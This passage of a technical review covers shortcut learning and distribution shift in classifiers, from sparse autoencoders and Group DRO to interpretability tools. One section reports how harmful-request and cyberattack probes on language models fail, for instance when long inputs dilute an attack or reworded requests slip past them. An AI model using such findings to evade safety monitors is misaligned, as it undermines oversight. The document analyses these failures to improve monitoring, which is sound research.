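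Both methods need labels for the suspected attribute, at least in the data used to train the two comparison networks. A developer who has these labels for a test set can instead measure worst-group accuracy, which also revealed the problem in these experiments. The maps mainly help by showing where in the image the shortcut lies.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder looks for features without needing anyone to name them first. It is a small second network that tries to undo superposition. It turns a vector of activations h into a longer list of feature strengths f, most of them zero, and rebuilds h from that list:

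f = ReLU(Wₑh + bₑ), h′ = W_d f + b_d.

Training minimises |h − h′|² + λ Σₖ fₖ. The first term penalises inaccurate reconstruction, and the second penalises using many features at once. Each column dₖ of W_d is the direction of one feature. Developers usually interpret a feature by looking at the images that activate it most strongly.

Ablating feature k means subtracting fₖdₖ, its strength times its direction, from the activations and running the rest of the classifier as usual. For example, suppose a lesion classifier has two neurons, in which ink has the direction (0.6, 0.8) and an irregular outline has the direction (0.8, −0.6). A lesion with an ink strength of 2 and an outline strength of 1 then has activations of (2, 1). Switching off either neuron would remove some of both features, but subtracting 2 × (0.6, 0.8) removes only the ink and leaves (0.8, −0.6), the outline's contribution.

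But after a feature is removed, its absence can still affect the classifier's output. The earlier lesion model added 2.9 to the score if there was ink, subtracted 2.9 if there wasn't, and added or subtracted 1.7 depending on shape. If ablation makes every lesion look unmarked, the score is either −1.2 or −4.6, and the model classifies every lesion as harmless. Setting the ink term to zero, its midpoint, would leave a classifier that uses only shape. A developer therefore has to choose the replacement value carefully or retrain the later layers.

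Ablation can also miss part of the shortcut, because the autoencoder may split ink into several features, one for each pen colour, or leave some of it in the reconstruction error. Someone also still has to inspect the features and recognise which ones represent ink.

### Removing concepts and retraining

A concept bottleneck model makes this inspection easier because its last layer uses only concepts that people can examine. In *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining*, Enouen and Galhotra (2025) asked six people to mark the concepts that seemed spurious in two models, PIP-Net and Post-hoc CBM. PIP-Net learns about 100 to 200 concepts, each of which people see as a set of similar image patches. Post-hoc CBM has about 10 to 30, each described in words. The datasets were Waterbirds and MetaShift, which shows objects in different contexts.

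The researchers compared their method, CBDebug, with only deleting the marked concepts and with deleting them and then retraining normally. The table shows worst-group accuracy in percent.

| Model and data | Original | Deleted | Deleted and retrained | CBDebug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIP-Net, Waterbirds | 71.9 | 74.4 | 72.5 | 79.4 |
| PIP-Net, MetaShift | 52.4 | 55.0 | 53.3 | 57.3 |
| Post-hoc CBM, Waterbirds | 25.8 | 13.9 | 33.2 | 51.9 |
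| Post-hoc CBM, MetaShift | 84.5 | 73.9 | 84.4 | 89.3 |

Deletion helped PIP-Net a little but made Post-hoc CBM considerably worse, perhaps because its few remaining concepts were not enough for the task. Ordinary retraining often brought the shortcut back in another form. For example, after people removed "beach", "harbor" and "lake" from the waterbird concepts, the retrained model relied on "water".

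CBDebug uses the deleted concepts to change the training data. It scores every training image on them, then trains a small classifier to tell real pairs of scores and labels from pairs with shuffled labels. If the classifier estimates a probability η that an image's pair is shuffled, the image gets a weight of η/(1 − η). Suppose the background matches the bird in 95% of images and would match in 50% after shuffling. Matching images then get a weight of 0.5/0.95, or about 0.53, and mismatched ones get 0.5/0.05, or 10. In 100 images, the 95 matching ones together have the same total weight as the five mismatched ones. CBDebug also mixes pictures of the unwanted concepts into the images with low weights, so a waterbird on water may have some bamboo pasted over it.

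Post-hoc CBM's 51.9% on Waterbirds varied widely across sessions, with a standard deviation of 16 points, and using the weights alone gave 55.6%. Enouen and Galhotra also had a language model judge the written concepts in place of the human users. With this setup, CBDebug raised worst-group accuracy on CelebA from 8.7% to 51.3%, while average accuracy fell from 76.2% to 68.7%.

### Comparing five repairs

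Other repairs work on ordinary networks that have no list of readable concepts. Delzer and Bender compared five of these repairs on small, heavily biased datasets. Two use no explanations: last-layer retraining on equal numbers of examples from every group, and Group DRO, which puts more weight on groups with a high loss.

Two others use a concept activation vector v for the spurious feature. P-ClArC changes the activations a to

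a − v(v · a) + v(v · z),

where v has length 1 and z is the average activation of images without the feature. Every image then has the same amount of the feature. RR-ClArC leaves the activations alone but adds (∇f(a) · v)² to the training loss, which penalises the network for being sensitive to the feature.

The fifth method, counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD), uses a generative model to edit each image just enough to change the classifier's answer. If the classifier relies on a watermark to recognise smiles, the edit may make the watermark bolder and leave the mouth unchanged. A teacher, who could be a human expert, sees that the person is still not smiling, and CFKD then adds the edited image to the training set with its original label. This gives the classifier more examples from the rare groups where the shortcut fails, such as watermarked images of people who aren't smiling.

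The table averages Delzer and Bender's results over all nine dataset versions. Mean accuracy gives each of the four groups equal weight. The first four repairs were given the true group labels.

| Repair | Mean accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64.7% | 22.3% |
| Last-layer retraining | 68.8% | 35.8% |
| Group DRO | 71.3% | 48.4% |
| P-ClArC | 75.2% | 47.9% |
| RR-ClArC | 78.9% | 60.5% |
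| CFKD | 84.1% | 63.4% |

CFKD had the highest mean accuracy on six of the nine versions. But on one version of the tissue data, it left mean accuracy at 75.4% and lowered worst-group accuracy from 42.1% to 36.2%.

The comparison also favours CFKD in some ways. CFKD's teacher was a network trained on data without the shortcut, and a developer who had such a network would have little need to repair the biased one. A human teacher would have had to judge about 4,000 edited images per dataset. Bender also helped to invent CFKD.

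Last-layer retraining probably did worse than it could have because it had to reuse images from the original training set, only 32 of them for most datasets. The network had usually memorised them all, including the exceptions to the shortcut, so the loss was close to zero and retraining changed almost nothing. Overfitting can make a shortcut harder to remove in this way. On images of ovarian follicles, however, the network got only 81.6% of the retraining images right, and retraining raised mean accuracy from 72.5% to 82.7%.

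Developers often have no group labels. When Delzer and Bender used labels from SpRAy instead of the true ones, RR-ClArC's mean accuracy on the follicles fell from 79.8% to 68.8%, which is lower than without any repair. Choosing between versions of a repaired network was also unreliable, because the rare groups had only two images each in most validation sets, so one image could change a group's accuracy by 50 percentage points.

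### Training a network to give better explanations

Explanation-guided training builds the explanation into the training loss:

loss = prediction loss + λ × explanation loss.

The explanation loss is high when the attribution map highlights pixels that a person has marked as irrelevant. Researchers hope that a network with better maps will also use better evidence.

Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, tested this on small pictures of clothing pasted onto photographs. The shortcut was a coloured square in the corner, the type of background or a colour cast over the whole image, and it matched the class in up to 95% of training images. Two of the training methods they tried used the attribution map. One penalised importance outside the clothing, and the other trained the map to match the clothing's outline. Two others changed the training images. One showed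 the network the clothing alone, and the other discouraged confident answers when the clothing was missing.

The methods that acted on the map increased the share of importance inside the clothing by up to 14 percentage points on average. But they improved accuracy by at most 1.6 points on average when the shortcut no longer matched the class. Changing the images raised accuracy by up to 4.8 points, mostly through training on the clothing alone. Training on the clothing alone also made networks rely more on the clothing and less on the shortcut, at least for squares and strongly linked backgrounds. It worked less well for the colour cast, which also covers the clothing.

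The researchers chose λ separately for each method and dataset, based on accuracy on images where the shortcut was random. Someone who doesn't know the shortcut has no such images, so they would probably see smaller gains than these.

A simple function shows how a map can improve without a change in the network's behaviour. Suppose the amount of ink t ranges from 0 to 1 and adds 3t² − 2t³ to the score for cancer. The gradient is 6t(1 − t), which is zero when the lesion is either unmarked or fully marked. A penalty on gradients outside the lesion would therefore be zero for the ink in both images, although full marking adds 1 to the score. Dembinsky and colleagues used plain gradients in their explanation loss, so their networks could in principle have satisfied it this way.

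They also measured the explanations' faithfulness by checking whether altering the highlighted pixels changed the network's output. When backgrounds were strongly linked to the class, training on the clothing alone improved accuracy and reduced reliance on the shortcut, but faithfulness fell for all six kinds of explanation tested. A faithful map can also highlight a coloured square if the network relies on that square. So neither a plausible map nor a faithful one shows that the network uses the right evidence.

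### What has to be known in advance?

Group labels are the hardest requirement to meet, because a developer has to identify the shortcut and then label images for it. RR-ClArC's result on the follicles suggests that labels guessed from clusters of heatmaps are a risky substitute. Testing for a shortcut is less demanding, because TCAV needs only a set of examples. For attribution maps, Adebayo and colleagues advise using images that contain the suspected signal and computing the map for the class linked to that signal.

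People who look through a list of concepts or autoencoder features don't need to suspect a shortcut beforehand, but they do need to recognise it when they see it. They can realistically recognise beaches and bamboo, but are much less likely to recognise a slight blur or whatever reveals a patient's sex in a brain scan.

The most promising methods for removing unknown shortcuts are probably those that require a person to know the task but not the shortcut. Someone can outline a piece of clothing without knowing what else the network has been using, although an outline doesn't help much when the shortcut is a colour cast. In CFKD, a pathologist would only have to say whether an edited slide still shows cancer, without knowing that the classifier had been relying on the stain. But Delzer and Bender used a network in place of the pathologist, so their results don't show how well a real expert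 would judge thousands of artificial slides.

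## Can a network's internals predict how it will behave on new data?

Examining a classifier's internals is most useful if it shows how the classifier will behave on new data. This can work in small transformers, even when their outputs on familiar data don't indicate how they will behave. But many of the tools used to examine a network's internals are themselves trained classifiers, and their accuracy often drops sharply when the inputs change.

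### Networks that agree only on familiar data

In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small transformers to accept or reject strings of up to 40 brackets. Two rules fit the training data perfectly. The counting rule accepts a string if it has as many opening brackets as closing ones. The nesting rule also requires that, reading from the left, closing brackets never outnumber opening ones. All the training strings passed both rules, like "(())", or failed both, like "((()". The out-of-distribution test used 1,000 strings like "())(()", which passes the counting rule but fails the nesting rule.

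The networks had one to three layers and differed in their random seeds, the order of their training data and the strength of weight decay. All of them reached at least 99% accuracy on held-out ID strings. On the OOD strings, 66 networks accepted all of them, as the counting rule requires, and 28 rejected at least 90%, close to what the nesting rule requires. This is an unusually clear case of underspecification, because the researchers knew both rules in advance.

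Another 18 networks classified the OOD strings by the first bracket alone, accepting any string that began with an opening bracket. This rule would be right only about 75% of the time on the ID data, because it accepts half of the strings that should be rejected, so the networks must have used a more accurate method there. All 18 were among the 30 one-layer networks trained without weight decay. The one-layer networks trained with weight decay all followed the counting rule.

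Many one-layer networks that ended up counting seemed to go through a first-bracket phase earlier in training. The behaviour of the 18 networks is clear, but the explanation for it is a hypothesis. Li and colleagues suggest that these networks kept the first-bracket heuristic as a leftover circuit and learned to suppress it only on ID strings.

The experiment bears on overfitting, dependence on training data and opacity. None of the networks had overfitted, since their generalisation gaps were at most one percentage point. If nesting is the intended rule, the shift gap was still about 45 points for the first-bracket networks and 100 points for the 66 networks that always counted. Weight decay, a standard remedy for overfitting, removed the first-bracket rule even though the networks had not overfitted. Because the networks were opaque, telling them apart required either testing them on OOD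 strings or finding a way to interpret their internals.

### Reading the rule from attention

For each position in the input, an attention head in a transformer gives weights to the other positions, and these weights determine how much information the head takes from each. The bracket networks produced their answer at a special token after the last bracket, so the researchers looked at the weights for that token.

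A bracket violates nesting if closing brackets outnumber opening ones up to and including that bracket. In "())(()", the surplus of opening brackets runs 1, 0, −1, 0, 1, 0, so only the third bracket is a violation. An attention head tracks violations if its weights on the violating brackets are all higher, or all lower, than its weights on the rest. The researchers called a head hierarchical if it did this on at least 80% of the in-distribution strings that contained both violating and non-violating brackets.

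No one-layer network had a hierarchical head or learned the nesting rule. Among the 180 deeper networks, 96% of those with a hierarchical head rejected more than half of the out-of-distribution strings. However, 32% of the networks that rejected more than half had no hierarchical head, so checking for one would have missed them.

Li and colleagues also tested predictions on held-out networks, scoring them by AUROC, the chance that a random nesting network is ranked above a random non-nesting one (guessing gives 0.5). Predictions based on hierarchical heads scored 0.85, and those based on each network's depth, width and weight decay scored 0.95. But when the held-out networks had a combination of depth and weight decay that the predictor had never seen, predictions from these settings scored 0.54, barely better than guessing, while those from the heads scored 0.73. Attention patterns were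 therefore most useful when the predictor had no similar networks to learn from.

Predicting this well did not require understanding the heads. A predictor using five simple attention statistics, such as the largest weight, scored 0.88 and 0.75 in the same two tests, although none of the statistics was defined in terms of nesting.

The researchers found a similar signal in 79 larger language models trained to turn statements into questions. Given "My dog who doesn't sing does dance", a model has to move "does" to the front, but its training sentences were also compatible with moving the first auxiliary verb. Models with an attention head that focused on the main clause's auxiliary in ordinary sentences were more likely to handle new sentences like this one correctly (AUROC 0.76).

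### Does a predictive pattern have to be a cause?

To test whether the bracket networks relied on these attention patterns, the researchers forced every head to spread its attention evenly. ID accuracy fell by only 0.6% on average, but behaviour on OOD strings often changed considerably. Networks with heads that had consistently attended more to violations now followed the nesting rule less closely, as one would expect if those heads helped to apply it.

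Networks with sign-matching heads, the more common type of hierarchical head, moved closer to the nesting rule. A sign-matching head favours violations only when the whole string has more closing brackets than opening ones. The OOD strings have equal numbers of each, so the head favours the brackets that look fine, which might hide the evidence that a string is badly nested. The pattern worked against the nesting rule even though it was a sign of that rule.

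That result depends on how the researchers sorted the heads. They had classified the heads by their behaviour on OOD strings, and a quarter of those that were sign-matching on ID strings switched to favouring violations on OOD strings. When they classified heads by ID behaviour, which is all a forecaster would have, removing the patterns tended to weaken the nesting rule for both types. In the question task, removing the predictive heads' patterns changed almost nothing. Li and colleagues describe the reversal as proof that such cases exist, not as a general result.

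In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) put much more trust in causal evidence. They tried to predict whether the language model Llama-3-8B-Instruct had answered a question correctly. Their five tasks included checking whether a price lies between two bounds, working out which of two people a sentence refers to, recalling facts and answering multiple-choice exam questions.

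The researchers' best method, counterfactual simulation, starts from an intermediate result that the model is known to use, such as whether the price is above the lower bound. They copy the model's internal value for this result from the test question into its processing of another question that it normally gets right. If the model is solving the test question in its usual way, its answer to the other question should change as the known algorithm implies. They repeat this with several other questions and score how often, or how strongly, the expected change occurs.

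The table compares this method with the model's confidence in its answer and with a probe on the last token of the question. A probe is a small classifier that reads one property from a network's activations. The scores are AUROCs for telling right answers from wrong ones.

| Questions | Confidence | Probe | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prices, original form | 0.793 | 0.955 | 0.907 |
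| Prices, different currency format | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.856 |
| People, original form | 0.935 | 0.822 | 0.999 |
| People, names from another language | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.997 |
| Exam questions, original form | 0.810 | 0.804 | 0.785 |
| Exam questions, distracting text added | 0.770 | 0.694 | 0.810 |

The probe was the best of the three on ordinary price questions and the worst when the currency changed. Counterfactual simulation did best in eight of ten OOD settings, and Huang and colleagues report an average AUROC 13.84% higher than that of earlier methods. But it has to run the model many times for each question, and it can be used only if someone has already found the mechanism. Its advantage was small on exam questions, where researchers know little about the mechanism.

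Huang and colleagues conclude that only features the model uses can reliably predict its behaviour. Li and colleagues disagree, because the heads in their experiments predicted behaviour without contributing to it. They compare these heads to inherited traits that occur together, such as red hair and an unusual response to painkillers, since one trait can predict the other without causing it.

The two papers address different questions, which explains part of their disagreement. Li and colleagues compared many networks and predicted each one's rule before it had seen any OOD string. A by-product of learning the rule is enough for that prediction. Huang and colleagues judged individual answers from one model, with the new question available. A by-product is probably less likely to keep tracking correct answers when the questions change.

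Causal influence was not enough to predict behavior on new data in either study. Huang and colleagues found internal values in early layers that strongly affected the answer but predicted its correctness poorly, perhaps because the model computes them easily whether or not it goes on to answer correctly. In the bracket networks, the effect of removing an attention pattern on ID accuracy had a correlation of only 0.24 with the effect on OOD accuracy, so causal tests on familiar data did not reliably predict effects on unfamiliar data.

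### Image classifiers and reasoning models

In *Can Circuit Alignment Predict OOD Generalization?*, Banerjee, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2026) applied a similar idea to image classifiers. For each class in each style of image, they extracted the circuit that contributes most to recognising that class. A network's score is the average similarity between circuits for the same class in different styles, minus the average similarity between circuits for different classes.

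On PACS, a collection of images in four styles, the scores of 48 networks had a rank correlation of 0.88 with the networks' accuracy on a style left out of training. The best of three older measures, which compare activations instead of circuits, reached 0.58. The paper also proves that the scores recover the true ranking as the number of sampled styles grows, but the proof assumes that more accurate networks have higher scores, which is much of what it would need to show.

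The experiment is therefore the main evidence, and it may have been a fairly easy test. The 48 networks ranged from simple multilayer perceptrons to vision transformers, so their ID accuracy probably varied a lot, and ID accuracy alone predicts OOD accuracy well for many shifts. Ranking networks with nearly equal ID accuracy would show more clearly how much the circuits help predict OOD accuracy.

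Early results for large reasoning models are weaker. The *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) is a competition to predict whether a model that has solved an olympiad-level mathematics problem will also solve altered versions of it. The organisers tested two baseline methods on a model with eight billion parameters. A probe, which examines the model's internals more directly, was right 58% of the time (±7.5 points), compared with 50% for guessing. A classifier based on the model's confidence while it reasoned was right 69% of the time.

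### Probes learn shortcuts too

Probes have the same weaknesses as the networks they read. A linear probe takes a list of activations x from one layer and computes the score

w · x + b,

where the weights w and the offset b come from training on labelled examples. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes with 3,584 to 5,120 weights on at most 450 prompts. With so many more weights than examples, high training accuracy is little evidence that a probe has found the intended property.

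A probe can be highly accurate on held-out data and still fail on data from a new source. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, studied probes that detect harmful requests to language models. The probes were over 98% accurate on data from the same sources as their training examples. One probe for Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct scored 99.4% on such data but recognised only 0.5% of the harmful requests in another collection. It still classified 94.6% of harmless requests from a new source correctly, because it labelled nearly all the new requests as harmless.

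The harmful and harmless training examples came from different collections, so their phrasing was a spurious feature, like the students' age in the blood-test story. Simple classifiers that counted words and short phrases did almost as well as the probes on in-distribution data. The researchers then made harmful requests harmless while keeping their structure, for example by replacing "bomb" with "bread". The probes classified only 8% to 37% of these as harmless. When the researchers also rephrased the edited requests, accuracy rose to between 83% and 100%.

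To keep the probes from relying on alarming words, Tsatsos trained them on prompts in which such words appear in both safe and unsafe requests. On held-out prompts of this kind, the probes' AUROC was 0.15 to 0.20 higher than that of a text-only classifier. On prompts from other sources, the advantage ranged from 0.03 to 0.20, and the probes flagged 29% to 42% of harmless requests that sounded harmful. The probes seem to detect something beyond the wording, though less than the first test suggested.

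In *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026) trained over 2,000 probes to predict how reliable a language model's answers are. Their score is 1 for a perfect ordering of the answers and 0 for a random one. The table shows results for short answers from Llama-3.1-8B.

| Method | Same dataset | Several other datasets | One other dataset, same task |
|---|---|---|---|
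| Probe on a middle layer | 0.63 | 0.46 | 0.26 |
| Probe on the last layer | 0.54 | 0.26 | −0.12 |
| Probability the model gave its answer | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.57 |

The choice of layer made a modest difference on familiar data and a large one on new data. For short answers, almost no probe beat the model's own probability outside the probe's training distribution, even though using that probability requires no training. For long answers, the probability was useless and most probes were close to chance on new data, although they did better when a language model graded the answers. Probes trained separately on each dataset could still find the signal, so the information was present in the new data but related to the activations in a different way.

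Sparse autoencoders also learn from data. In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) cite a case in which a feature linked to refusing requests appeared in chat data but did not carry over to ordinary web text. They argue that researchers should test an interpretation by its predictions on new inputs, as they would any other scientific claim.

### Long inputs and conversations

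A probe can fail when the length of its input changes, even if the meaning stays the same. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes Google DeepMind's probes for detecting requests for help with cyberattacks. The table shows the share of attacks that two of the probes missed.

| Probe | Short inputs | Long inputs | Conversations with several turns |
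|---|---|---|---|
| Average over the whole input | 13.7% | 99.1% | 63.3% |
| Highest average over any ten tokens | 8.6% | 3.0% | 26.3% |

Averaging fails because a long input dilutes the attack. Suppose a 100-token request scores 2 per token, and someone places it among 900,000 tokens of harmless code that score −1 each. The average falls from 2 to almost −1. The second probe, which also gives some tokens more weight than others, avoids most of this problem by taking the highest score from any short stretch. But a long input gives more chances for a false alarm. One of the other probes that used maximum scores caught every long attack but also flagged 82% of harmless long inputs.

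Neither probe in the table had trained on long inputs. For a probe with another design, adding long inputs to the training data cut the share of long attacks it missed from 87.9% to 1.3%, but training took 22 times the resources. The probes had trained on multi-turn conversations and still missed many attacks in new ones, so more varied data is not always enough. Kramár and colleagues saw little or no overfitting on their validation data, so most of these misses seem to come from the change in inputs.

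### Making probes easier to transfer

Anchoring replaces an example's activations with its angles to a fixed set of reference examples, called anchors. If g(x) is the list of activations for example x, its coordinate for anchor a is

arccos[ g(x) · g(a) / (|g(x)| |g(a)|) ].

Suppose x has activations (0.6, 0.8) and two anchor examples have (1, 0) and (0, 1). Its angles to the anchors are about 53° and 37°. If another network represents the same three examples with every direction rotated by 90°, all the activations change but the angles do not. A probe that takes the angles as input can therefore work on both networks.

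*Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (Bakker and Louizos, 2026) found that anchoring can also help when the network stays the same and the data change. Probes were trained on partial solutions from one collection of mathematics problems to predict whether the final answer would be correct, then tested on another collection. Anchored probes had an AUROC of 0.753, versus 0.630 for ordinary ones. Anchoring also helped in every transfer between trivia datasets, but not between two safety datasets, where probes averaged 0.779 with anchoring and 0.783 without it.

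Probes often worked when transferred to another network, but on mathematics the probe transferred to GPT-OSS-20B failed, scoring only 0.524. A probe trained on GPT-OSS-20B itself reached about 0.785, so the network contained the information. A developer who reused the old probe would need some labelled answers from the new network to discover that the probe no longer worked.

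## Which training methods reduce overfitting and dependence on the training distribution?

Standard methods for reducing overfitting narrow the generalisation gap, but they can leave a model's reliance on shortcuts unchanged or even increase it. The most reliable methods for reducing that reliance use extra information, such as data from another source or labels that identify where a shortcut fails. Without such information, few methods consistently beat well-tuned ordinary training.

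### Limiting how closely a network fits

Weight decay adds a penalty on large weights to the training loss:

average loss + λ Σ wᵢ².

Weight decay adds λ times the sum of the squared weights to the training loss. Each gradient step of size η then multiplies every weight by 1 − 2ηλ, in addition to adjusting it to fit the data. With η = 0.1 and a common default of λ = 0.0001, a weight that doesn't help fit any training example shrinks to 37% of its size in about 50,000 steps. With λ = 0.1, this takes about 50 steps. If a weight helps fit many examples, their gradients keep counteracting the shrinkage, while a weight that stores a single example tends to fade.

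Early stopping ends training before the network has fitted all the training data, usually when accuracy on held-out data is highest. Dropout switches off randomly chosen units at each training step, which makes it harder for the network to rely on a few particular units to identify an example.

At their usual strengths, weight decay and dropout often don't prevent a network from fitting its training data perfectly. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) used default weight decay to train ResNet-50 image classifiers and dropout to train the language model BERT. Every model reached at least 99.9% training accuracy, even on the group where it did worst.

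The researchers then raised λ on Waterbirds from 0.0001 to 1, which prevented a perfect fit. The average generalisation gap fell from 2.7 to 1.9 points, but worst-group test accuracy fell from 60.0% to 21.3%. With early stopping instead, worst-group accuracy fell to 6.7%. A network that can't fit everything has to get some examples wrong, and under ERM the errors fall on the rare groups because they hardly affect the average. Waterbirds on land make up 56 of the 4,795 training images, so getting all of them wrong adds only 1.2 points to the training error.

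Penalties can also have the opposite effect. In *Elastic Representation*, Wen, Wang and colleagues (2025) simulated a regression problem with three training domains and one unseen domain. The table shows the average squared error.

| Penalty | Training data | New ID data | Unseen domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0009 | 29.30 | 63.90 |
| Squared weights | 0.10 | 3.59 | 13.62 |
| Absolute and squared weights | 0.17 | 3.16 | 11.77 |

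Both gaps became much smaller. The labels in this simulation did not depend on the spurious features, so the unpenalised model had probably overfitted by using those features to fit noise. But a network needs only small weights to use a shortcut that holds across most of the training data, such as water behind a waterbird, so a weight penalty does little to stop the network from using it.

Wen and colleagues also developed ElRep, a version for deep networks that penalises the size of the last layer's activations and needs no group labels. Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness*, report that ElRep raised worst-group accuracy on coloured digits from 30.9% to 46.5% but reached only 72.1% on MetaShift, compared with 82.6% for ERM.

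### Changing the training data

Data augmentation adds altered copies of the training examples with the same labels. *Inspect, Understand, Overcome* (Houben, Abrecht and colleagues, 2021) lists flipping, cropping, rotating and changing the colours of images among the basic methods, and recommends augmentation when a shortage of data leads to overfitting. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) describes augmentation as a way to remove features, because a network trained on rotated images with unchanged labels learns to ignore rotation.

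Augmentation can also reduce the drop in accuracy on data from a different distribution, if it varies the right feature. For example, when ink around lesions predicts cancer in the training images, a developer could paint ink around randomly chosen lesions so that ink no longer predicts cancer, but would have to know about the ink first. Random colour changes require less knowledge and might also reduce the model's reliance on ink, but they could hide colours that doctors use in diagnosis.

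Label cleaning finds wrong labels and corrects or removes them. This prevents the harm from fitting them, including the errors that Nakkiran and Bansal found concentrated in one kind of animal. It may also help under distribution shift, since the negative link between ID and OOD accuracy in the satellite experiment appeared only with wrong labels. But automatic cleaning is risky when a network relies on a shortcut. Wrongly labelled images tend to have high loss and high self-influence, and so do correctly labelled images of birds on unusual backgrounds. A program that deletes such images could remove the examples that contradict the shortcut.

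More data from the same source narrows the generalisation gap because chance patterns in a small sample rarely persist in a larger one. Training error and error on new in-distribution data both approach the error of the best rule that training can find for that distribution. If that rule is a shortcut, extra data only makes the estimate of it more precise.

More data from the same source helps in new settings mainly when overfitting was the reason the network used a shortcut, as in the earlier linear example, where 1,000 training examples worked and 100 didn't. In the invented lesion example, the ink rule has 5% error in the original clinics and 50% in a clinic that doesn't mark lesions. Suppose a network trained on 500 photographs fits them perfectly and has 12% error on new photographs from the same clinics, while one trained on 50,000 has 5% error on both its training photographs and new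 ones. The generalisation gap falls from 12 points to zero. But if both networks call every unmarked lesion harmless, both have 50% error in the new clinic, so the shift gap grows from 38 to 45 points.

Data from a second source can change which rule is best. Suppose half the photographs now come from a hospital that never marks lesions. For an unmarked lesion with a cancerous shape, the odds of cancer become (0.05 + 1) × 0.85 to (0.95 + 1) × 0.15, or about three to one. The best classifier now uses shape for unmarked lesions and ink for marked ones. Its error is 12.5% on the pooled training distribution and 15% in another clinic without ink, so the shift gap is only 2.5 points, but its error in the original clinics rises from 5% to 10%.

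Pooling training data from several domains does not always favour the classifier with the lower worst-case error. The 2025 paper *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?* gives an example with two classifiers. One has 30% error in every domain, while the other has no error in half the domains and 50% in the rest. Empirical risk minimization (ERM) selects the second because its average error is lower, at 25%.

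### What broad pretraining leaves unsolved

Broad pretraining also adds sources, but it helps mainly with images that the pretrained network already represents well. In *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2024) studied methods that fine-tune CLIP, a network trained to match images with their captions. Before fine-tuning, they measured how closely CLIP's representation of each test image matched that of the correct class name. Accuracy after fine-tuning was close to zero for some of the worst-matched images and nearly perfect for the best-matched ones.

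This match predicted accuracy better than whether a similar picture appeared among 400 million pretraining images. All the fine-tuning methods did poorly on badly matched images, and recent methods did no better than older ones. On well-matched images, some methods beat a network trained on the target domain. Recent progress on these benchmarks may therefore come more from pretraining than from the fine-tuning methods.

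*Domain Generalization via Text-Anchored Information Bottleneck* (2026) compares fine-tuning methods with a linear classifier trained on the pretrained network's features. When the pretrained network was strong, other leading methods often gained almost nothing over this baseline, and some did worse. The paper's own method kept a clear advantage.

### Group DRO and why it needs regularisation

Group distributionally robust optimisation (Group DRO) trains on the group with the highest loss instead of the average. Developers must first label each training example's group, such as waterbirds on land. Training then looks for the parameters that minimise

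max over groups g of (1/n_g) Σ loss(f(xᵢ), yᵢ),

where n_g is the number of training examples in group g and the sum runs over that group.

The loss on any mixture of the groups is a weighted average of the group losses, so it can't exceed the largest one. Likewise, a classifier with 90% worst-group accuracy stays at least 90% accurate overall even if the proportions of the groups change. Neither bound applies to a group that is missing from the data.

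In practice, training gives each group a weight and raises the weights of groups with high losses. Suppose two groups start with equal weights and have losses of 0.2 and 1.2. Multiplying each weight by the exponential of its group's loss and rescaling the weights to sum to 100% gives about 27% and 73%. The next update to the network depends mostly on the second group. Real training changes the weights much less at each step.

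Like reweighting, group DRO has little effect in a network that can fit all its training data, because no group has a high loss any more. It then doesn't favour a network that recognises birds over one that uses the background and has memorised the exceptions. The results of Sagawa and colleagues show how much regularisation matters. The table gives worst-group test accuracy in percent.

| Data and regularisation | ERM | Group DRO |
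|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, standard | 60.0 | 76.9 |
| Waterbirds, strong weight decay | 21.3 | 84.6 |
| Waterbirds, early stopping | 6.7 | 86.0 |
| CelebA, standard | 41.1 | 41.1 |
| CelebA, strong weight decay | 37.8 | 86.7 |
| CelebA, early stopping | 25.0 | 88.3 |

On CelebA, Group DRO alone did not improve worst-group accuracy and strong weight decay alone slightly reduced it, but together they more than doubled it. A strongly regularised network can no longer fit all the training data, so the training objective determines which group it fits poorly. On MultiNLI, a collection of sentence pairs, stronger weight decay did not help Group DRO, but early stopping raised its worst-group accuracy from 66.4% to 77.7%.

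Small groups still overfit more. With strong weight decay on Waterbirds, Group DRO's accuracy was 15.4 points lower on test images than on training images in the smallest group, and 1.0 point lower in the largest. The researchers therefore added C/√n_g to each group's loss, where n_g is the number of training images in the group. With C = 2, this adds 0.27 for a group of 56 images and 0.03 for a group of 3,498, so training gives the small group more weight. Worst-group accuracy rose from 84.6% to 90.5%, while average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%.

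### Training on a small balanced set

Subsampling the larger groups gives much of the same benefit. On Waterbirds, this leaves 224 of the 4,795 images. Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) found in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* that subsampling reached 89.1% worst-group accuracy there, compared with 85.5% for ERM and 87.1% for Group DRO. Over four datasets, the averages were 78.8% for subsampling, 73.5% for ERM and 80.5% for Group DRO. Most of Group DRO's advantage came from MultiNLI, where it led subsampling by about nine points.

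A pass over the data took five minutes with subsampling and 39 with Group DRO. Subsampling also doesn't need strong regularisation, but it can raise the average error. On CelebA, the large network that Sagawa and colleagues trained on subsampled data had about twice the usual average error of ordinary training on the full data.

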